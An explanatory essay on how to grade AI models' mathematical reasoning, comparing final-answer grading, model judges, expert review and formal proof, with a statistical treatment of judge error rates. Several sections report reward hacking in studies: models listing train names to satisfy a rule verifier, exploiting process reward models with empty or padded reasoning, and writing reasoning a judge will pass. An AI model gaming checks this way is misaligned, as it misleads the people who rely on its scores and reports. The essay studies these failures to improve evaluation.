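One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on the answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the correct answer, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes overtook the trained one. Other researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. But when an attempt counted only if a smaller model also judged its reasoning correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at up to 1,024 attempts.

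One AIME problem shows how the untrained model could get a correct answer without valid reasoning. The problem is about rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number less than BD² for every such rhombus, where BD is a diagonal. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which should give BD² = 960. It then placed a corner at (BD/2, BD/2), which is farther from the origin than the correct distance of BD/2. Requiring that point to lie on the hyperbola gives BD² = 480, the correct answer.

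The judge also checked for missing steps, so part of the trained model's lead may come from writing its arguments out more fully. Wen and colleagues mention that the model may also have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors. The lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC problems and absent on Minerva, which has many physics questions. A different model, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions before its answer-only training, showed no clear lead on AIME with many attempts.

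Wen and colleagues then repeated the training and tracked the solutions. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the start, as their argument predicts. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question only about 70% of its correct answers had reasoning the judge accepted. If the model always gets a question right but some of its solutions are still invalid, g is 1 and answer-only rewards can't remove those solutions.

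*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same collection of problems and found less improvement. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The paper counts a solution as flawed if any step is invalid, so some of these solutions may contain only harmless slips. Still, a constant share as accuracy rose means both π and g were rising. If accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%, for example, π would go from 0.21 to 0.42 and g from 0.11 to 0.31.

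Ding and colleagues found that flawed solutions that reach the right answer help training at first, when the model can produce little else, and hinder it later. They therefore give +1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed one with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, the average reward is negative, so 0 is above average and training encourages flawed solutions. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, 0 is below average and training discourages them. This scoring reduced the share of flawed solutions and improved accuracy on both years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond.

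Flawed solutions can also be useful for training another model. Wen and colleagues trained fresh copies of the base model on solutions with correct answers from different stages of training. The copies trained on late solutions were more accurate than those trained on early ones, even when the judge had found errors in the late solutions. But the comparison measured only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the new models learned to make the same errors.

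### Rewarding the reasoning instead

Mang and colleagues compared rewarding final answers with rewarding whole solutions by training two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems. One copy received 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For the other, a reward model scored the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric for that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, which list what a sound solution must establish whatever method it uses, such as that a divisor isn't zero.

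| AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts per problem | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with a correct answer and checked reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Miracle steps, the unexplained jumps to a correct result, fell from 175 to 50 across the study's four problem sets. Unchecked preconditions fell from 232 to 113, but unverified assumptions fell only from 213 to 167. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes.

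The improvement is large, even for a set of only 30 problems, but it isn't clear how much comes from the rubrics. Gemini also produced the scores that the reward model learned from, and Mang and colleagues didn't test a version in which Gemini scored solutions without a rubric. A score out of ten also gives the model more to learn from than a mark of right or wrong, which may help explain why its final answers improved so much. Gemini checked the final results too, though a human review found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model.

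These results don't conflict with those of Wen and colleagues. Wen compared a model trained on answers with the same model before training, while Mang compared two kinds of training. Answer-only rewards can improve reasoning while rewards for reasoning improve it more. Wen and Ding disagree more sharply. Wen found that the share of correct answers with valid solutions rises during answer-only training, while Ding found that it stays flat. The two studies used different models and judges, so either pattern may be possible.

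### Learning to list the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) reports a case where answer-only training taught the wrong method. In each puzzle, the model is given descriptions of some trains, told which ones go east, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grading program checks only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

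To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and tested the same rule again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of train names fails. GPT-5-nano passed the first check and failed the second on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, and GPT-5 did so on four. GPT-5-mini never did so at its lowest reasoning setting, but did more than 80 times at its highest. The models thought to lack training on final answers never listed trains in this way, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Two of the three Olmo models known to have had such training didn't list trains either.

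Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the ordinary check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. For the copy trained with the ordinary check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but it shows that changing the check can remove the incentive without anyone reading the reasoning.

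### When models exploit rewards for reasoning

Checking the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also learn to get high scores from the checker without reasoning correctly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems using only the scores of process reward models, which rate each step of a solution. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy is unsurprising for a model this small, but the scores should have been low too. One process reward model encouraged elaborate, flawed reasoning. The other scored a solution by its worst step, so the model learned to write very little, because a step with no content contains no error.

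A poor process reward can be worse than none, even when the results are less extreme than these. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), four of the five process rewards tested gave lower average accuracy than answer-only training, and one left the model worse than before training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger checkers reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it, and that a strong checker doesn't help with faults the rubric doesn't mention.

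One safeguard is to reward reasoning only when the final answer is correct. In *H²R* (2026), removing this condition lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 39.1%, and 34.2% of the responses with wrong answers received high scores for their reasoning. The condition blocks rewards for bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but a flawed solution with a correct answer still earns a reward if the process score misses the flaw.

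Mathematical reasoning is hard to check perfectly, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can check the reasoning perfectly. A model had to say whether a security policy would allow or block an action, and which features of the case determined the decision. The program could calculate those features exactly. Before training, the model's explanations scored 0.73 out of 1.

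| Reward during training | True score of the explanations afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact check of the reasons | 0.87 |
| Correct decision only | 0.71 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.67 |

The model learned almost nothing from the decision-only reward because it already made the right decision nearly every time, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave it no signal. The third reward did not penalize citing irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The explanations scored 0.94 under that reward.

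## Choosing between grading the answer and checking the reasoning

A test setter who doesn't trust final answers alone can have experts, language models or proof checkers examine the reasoning. These options differ widely in price, and each misses different faults.

### Expert readers

First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems on unpublished research mathematics, brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days in October 2026 to mark five systems' solutions to ten problems. This took about 60 days of expert work for at most 50 solutions. The ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cost $36 to produce.

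In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the reviewers marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written each solution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems. ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models many times and checks their work, solved nine and cost $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

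Researchers judge every substitute for expert grading by its agreement with experts, but experts don't always agree with each other. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians mark research-level proofs from 0 to 3. When several of them marked the same proofs, they gave the same score 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably about credit for partial progress. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges agreed nine times out of ten on the simpler question of whether a contest proof is correct.

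### Model judges

Language models are very good at comparing answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a model judged whether 800 olympiad answers matched the reference answers, and it agreed with people on all but nine.

Judging proofs is harder than grading final answers. The same team built a proof grader on Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it the problem, the solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 models, the grader's average marks had a correlation with the experts' of 0.96 on an easier set of 30 problems and 0.93 on a harder one. In another test, models sorted single proofs into four classes of roughly equal size, without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the right class 54% of the time.

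Both results can be true because averaging over 30 problems removes much of the error in individual marks, and a reference solution helps the grader. Luong and colleagues advise people to confirm individual marks, since their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unusual solutions. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, also gives its judge a reference proof. It runs a cheap model four times as the judge and accepts the solution if at least three verdicts are favourable.

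In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that people had already marked. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. One set of strict, step-by-step instructions cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% and generally made the models reject correct proofs.

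The judge often repeated the flawed step and approved it, or supplied the missing argument itself and passed the proof without mentioning the gap. One remedy uses the second failure by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Twelve sets of instructions together caught 137 of 140 errors, while the strictest one alone caught 108. But some also rejected many correct proofs, so Naik and colleagues' final version makes twelve calls and accepts a proof if at least eight approve. On one collection of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%.

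A verdict on whether a proof is valid is itself a final answer, with only two options, and a judge can get it right by bad reasoning. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, scoring each judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid proofs and on invalid ones. The best score was 76.0 out of 100 for verdicts alone, but only 65.1 when the judge's reasons also had to match the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave adequate reasons for rejecting only 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections relied on faulty or incomplete reasons.

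### Formal proof

With a proof checker such as Lean, neither the judge's leniency nor a reference answer matters, but errors can still enter when someone translates the problem into Lean's language. For example, suppose the problem asks which positive whole numbers n make 2^n − 7 a perfect square. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If the translator uses natural numbers throughout, 2 − 7 and 4 − 7 both equal 0, which is a perfect square, so Lean would accept a valid proof of a list of solutions that wrongly includes 1 and 2.

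The translator may also repair a gap in the argument while translating it. Lean then confirms that the theorem is true, but not that the original argument was valid. In physics, a formal proof also can't settle whether the equations describe the situation.

Naik and colleagues say that automatic translation still struggles with the breadth and ambiguity of ordinary written proofs. It is now possible for important results, though. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company released in September 2026 with a formal proof.

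### What a pass is worth

A judge's verdict changes the odds in the same way as a correct answer does. Let A be the probability that the judge passes a valid solution, and B the probability that it passes an invalid one. Then:

odds after a pass = odds before × A/B

odds after a fail = odds before × (1 − A)/(1 − B)

Ren and colleagues' panel of three models passed 158 of the 190 solutions in which experts found no shortcut, and 40 of the 103 in which they found one. A is therefore 0.83 and B is 0.39, so a pass raises the odds that experts found no shortcut by a factor of only 2.1. Experts found no shortcut in 65% of all 293 solutions and in 80% of the 198 that the panel passed.

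The table compares this panel with four of the judges Kong and colleagues tested. The last is a smaller model they trained on expert annotations.

| Judge | Passes valid solutions | Passes invalid solutions | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail divides the odds by | 65% becomes, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' panel (shortcuts only) | 83% | 39% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 80% |
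| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 1.6 | 10.5 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 1.8 | 8.2 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 27% | 3.0 | 3.5 | 85% |
| Kong and colleagues' trained judge | 79% | 15% | 5.3 | 4.1 | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.8 is so lenient that its approval means little, but a proof it rejects is very probably bad. GPT-5.5's approval is stronger evidence, though it rejects about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it is too strict about things like conventionally omitted steps. A marker could therefore use Claude Opus 4.8 first to discard bad proofs with little effort, but needs a judge with a small B to be confident that a proof is valid.

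These rates don't carry over to every collection of proofs. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that a model judge found hard to classify. In a held-out set of 94 proofs, their trained judge passed 15% of the invalid ones. But when the same judge graded attempts at doctoral-level problems by a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, it passed only 2.2% of all attempts, valid or not, so it must reject ordinary bad proofs far more reliably than the table suggests.

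### When the judge and the solver make the same mistakes

A marker who has both a correct answer and a pass may want to multiply the two likelihood ratios:

odds after both = π/(1 − π) × 1/g × A/B

This works only if B comes from invalid solutions that have correct answers. Arguments with wrong answers often contain cruder errors, so a B measured on all invalid solutions may be too low. Knowing that the answer is right may also make the judge more lenient. The blogger Lemmata suspected this in *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, an early test with 2025 models, after Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a gap in one of its own proofs but judged it not critical. Gemini passed two of its own six flawed proofs, and o3-mini-high passed five of its six.

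Ren and colleagues' study provides less evidence of favouritism. GPT-5.2 flagged 35% of its own solutions and 42% of other models', a difference the researchers call mild leniency. But the other two judges flagged 22% of GPT-5.2's solutions, compared with about 26% of a mixed sample, so its solutions may simply have contained fewer shortcuts.

Hard problems cause errors in both the judge and the solver, even when they are different models. Ren and colleagues found that judges miss shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves, and solvers also take shortcuts on hard problems. Suppose 40% of a model's correct answers on hard problems have valid solutions, and the judge passes 90% of valid solutions but also 60% of invalid ones. Out of 100 correct answers, 36 valid and 36 invalid solutions pass. The judge may score well on the test as a whole, but on these problems only 50% of the solutions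 it passes are valid, compared with 40% before judging.

Asking the same judge again doesn't help much if it repeats its mistakes. Kong and colleagues' trained judge reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if every reading is favourable. This rule lowered the share of valid proofs it passed from 81.4% to 79.4%, and the share of invalid ones from 23% to 15%. If the higher figures are the rates for a single reading, eight independent readings would have passed only 19% of the valid proofs and fewer than one in 100,000 of the invalid ones. The readings therefore usually agreed, even when they were wrong.

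Different models can also make the same mistake. Schmitt and colleagues describe several models independently taking the same unjustified shortcut, which can give a reader a false sense of consensus.

### When the reference answer is wrong

If the reference answer is wrong, final-answer grading will mark a correct answer wrong, however good the reasoning behind it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its FrontierMath problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) gives the final count as 135 of 350 problems revised and 12 removed, or 42% in total. Some of the errors may have been in the questions rather than the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), 19 of the faulty problems were in Tier 4, the hardest set. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 15 out of 48 came from the uncorrected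 version, so some of its answers that were marked wrong may have been right.

Stump and colleagues had the same trouble with their own 100 research-level questions. During the later rounds of testing, the question writers corrected four reference answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, with numerical answers chosen to be hard to guess. At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

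This is what one should expect with a strong solver. Let e be the share of reference answers that are wrong and a the solver's accuracy on the rest, and assume that the solver never matches a wrong reference answer. When the marker records a mismatch, the probability that the reference answer is at fault is:

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

As models become more accurate, a larger share of their recorded errors falls on questions whose reference answers are wrong. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, that share is 72% for a solver with 98% accuracy, but only 7% for one with 30% accuracy.

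Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine recorded errors from six physics tests. For the three tests that drew on public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of the 152 errors to the test or the grading program and four to the model. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as (√6/18)P, which is equal.

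On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47% to 79% as the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had scored nothing on the 86 dropped questions, removing them alone would have raised its accuracy from 47% to 82%. Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in an earlier run, so flawed questions on which it matched the reference answer would have stayed in.

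Apart from slips, a match with a wrong reference answer is evidence against valid reasoning, because a valid solution can't establish a wrong answer. What else the match suggests depends on the error in the key. Suppose the key says that six points divide a circle into 32 regions, when the true number is 31. A pupil who answers 32 has probably used the doubling rule, as the author of the key may have done. But suppose the key gives the number of primes below 1,000 as 186 because someone swapped two digits of 168. No natural mistake produces 186, so a solver who gives that answer has very likely seen the key.

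### Ranking models

Accuracy ranks models correctly if they all have the same g. For two models with valid-solution rates π₁ and π₂, the difference in accuracy is then:

a₁ − a₂ = (1 − g)(π₁ − π₂)

A large g shrinks the gap between the models but doesn't reverse it. The order can change only if the weaker reasoner is better at reaching correct answers through unsound reasoning. For example, a model with π = 0.4 and g = 0.4 scores 64%, while one with π = 0.5 and g = 0.1 scores 55%.

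IMProofBench was designed to compare answers with proofs. Its 77 private problems come from research mathematicians, who classify 23 of them as open research questions. A model with access to web search and mathematical software submits a proof, which the problem's author marks without knowing which model wrote it. The model then answers follow-up questions that a program can mark. One problem asks for a closed formula for the number of stable graphs of genus g with three edges, and the follow-ups ask for its value at g = 3, 8 and 10,000. A solver who finds only a formula containing a long sum can still compute all three values without fully answering the main question.

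Across the forty problems with both kinds of mark, the correlation between the follow-up scores and the proof marks was 0.51. GPT-5.4 came first on both, with 75% on the follow-ups and complete proofs for an estimated 49% of problems. Its lead on proofs over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 46%, was within the margin of error. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that answers are "a useful proxy for model ability" but that human grading gives a more refined view.

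A correlation of 0.51 means one score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. This is partly because the human marks are noisy, as the graders' 56.2% agreement shows, and partly because the follow-ups are different questions from the main one.

The MathArena project, which found signs of memorised AIME problems, makes the opposing case. Ren and colleagues note that the MathArena paper argues for grading proofs because a model can find a contest answer by pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration without proving it. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, a later study by members of the same group, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close on answers but far apart on proofs. Schmitt and colleagues themselves cite that study as evidence that final-answer tests aren't sufficient. Jasper Dekoninck is an author of the MathArena paper, *The Open Proof Corpus* and Schmitt and colleagues'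 paper, so the two sides differ more in emphasis than in belief.

In tests by Luong and colleagues, models that scored higher on final answers usually scored higher on proofs too, but there were large exceptions. The tests gave 13 models 400 olympiad questions with short answers and 30 easier proof problems that experts marked. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 68 ranked in the same order on both sets. But DeepSeek R1 and o3 were almost level on answers, at 60.8% and 61.1%, while their proof scores were 29.0% and 54.8%. Grok 4 scored 12 points higher than o3 on answers and 8 points lower on proofs.

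Grading final answers is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but a lead of a few points is weak evidence that a model reasons better. Faulty reference answers make little difference to this conclusion. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

### Estimating how much a model can do

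An estimate of π needs more than a ranking does, because a large g inflates the score even when it leaves the order unchanged. The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of the correct answers. If v is the share of them that have valid solutions, then:

π = a × v

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 problems right, and experts read 50 of those 600 solutions and find 40 valid. Then v, the share of correct answers that have valid solutions, is about 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.06. The share of all problems with both a correct answer and a valid solution, π, is about 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.55. That is precise enough for most purposes, and it requires reading 50 solutions instead of 600.

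A model judge can read all 600, but its pass rate isn't v. If it passes a share r of the correct answers, then:

v = (r − B) / (A − B)

With the rates for Ren and colleagues' panel, a pass rate of 80% would mean that 93% of the solutions were free of shortcuts. This correction is sensitive to A and B. If the panel passed only 30% of this model's solutions with shortcuts, the estimate would be 94%. If the panel instead passed 90% of its sound solutions, the estimate would be 80%. Experts should therefore measure A and B on a sample from the model in question.

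### Relying on one solution

Someone who wants to use a new result usually has no reference answer, so they can't grade the final answer against one. This doesn't matter if the answer can be checked directly, as a factorisation can. If they only need a number to be right, an independent calculation may be enough. Otherwise, they need to check the reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems, so the odds that one of its proofs is valid on a similar problem are about 7 to 3. To be 99% sure, a reader needs evidence that multiplies those odds by 42. By the rates in the table, a pass from GPT-5.5 multiplies them by 3, which gives a probability of 87%. A pass from Kong and colleagues' trained judge would give 93%. Several judges could add more evidence, but only to the extent that they don't miss the same errors.

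A formal proof is the strongest check here, provided that someone reads the formal statement carefully. Without one, an expert should start by checking the steps that make the problem much easier. Schmitt and colleagues found that models often make just one mistake, such as a simplifying assumption or a "well-known result" that isn't true, and present it with complete confidence.

### Testing the ability to prove

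Testing whether a model can write proofs requires a person or an automated judge to grade them. Kong and colleagues therefore removed true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions from their collection. GPT-5.5 scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones when the trained judge graded its proofs.

Graders who read the proofs can also assess qualities that a final answer doesn't show. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in the First Proof test had adequate citations, although seven were correct, and reviewers gave a third of ProofCouncil's responses a negative average mark for exposition. First Proof also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to submit nothing instead of a wrong proof. Models rarely choose to submit nothing unprompted.

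### Two tests and two decisions

The physics calculations in TheoPhysEval and the inequalities that Sheng and colleagues used show how much the right choice can vary between sets of problems. The values for the inequalities come from the earlier results for o1, counting a solution as valid if it passed all four judges. For the physics calculations, g is assumed to be 0.05, because unsound reasoning can reach the correct answer more often than a blind guess would.

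| | Physics calculations | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | o1 |
| Correct answers | 27 of 50 | 125 of 200 |
| π | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| g | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Correct answers with valid solutions | 96% | 13% |

On the physics test, marking the answers is enough to rank the models and estimate what they can do. If the test setter accepts nine valid solutions for every ten correct answers, g can be as high as 0.10 for DeepSeek and 0.83 for GPT-6 Astra. The experts' time is better spent checking the mismatches, where Chandra and colleagues found the errors in their own solutions.

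Reading a few solutions with correct answers would still be sensible, in case a model relied on a heuristic that rarely fails. A random sample of ten of Astra's 49 would be reasonable. If 12 of the 49 were invalid, the chance that all ten were valid would be only 4%. A larger test could aim for more certainty. If it produced thousands of solutions with correct answers, and 59 chosen at random were all valid, this would give 95% confidence that at least 95% of them are valid.

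On the inequalities, a correct answer is weak evidence of a valid solution, and adding a model judge doesn't make the evidence strong enough to rely on. Even if the trained judge's rates held for these problems, a pass would raise the probability of a valid solution only from 13% to 44%. Anyone who wants to rely on particular solutions needs experts to read them. Grading the answers first still saves work, since it removes 75 of o1's 200 solutions before the experts read any.

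A random sample of correct answers is enough to estimate π. Reading the solutions to 30 of o1's correct answers would give its π to within about eight percentage points. Doing the same for all 29 models that Sheng and colleagues tested would take at most 870 readings instead of 5,800. The sample has to be random because readers who pick suspicious-looking solutions will overestimate how common faults are. If the problems vary a lot in difficulty, the sample should also include enough of the hard ones, where false positives are most common.

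A model judge can help experts choose which solutions to read. Suppose 900 of 1,000 correct answers have valid solutions, and the judge has the same error rates as Ren and colleagues' panel. It would flag about 152 valid solutions and 61 invalid ones. The experts would then find 61 of the 100 invalid solutions by reading only these 213, about a fifth of the total. The other 39 would be among the 787 solutions that the judge passed, and the experts could estimate their number only by also reading a random sample of those 787.
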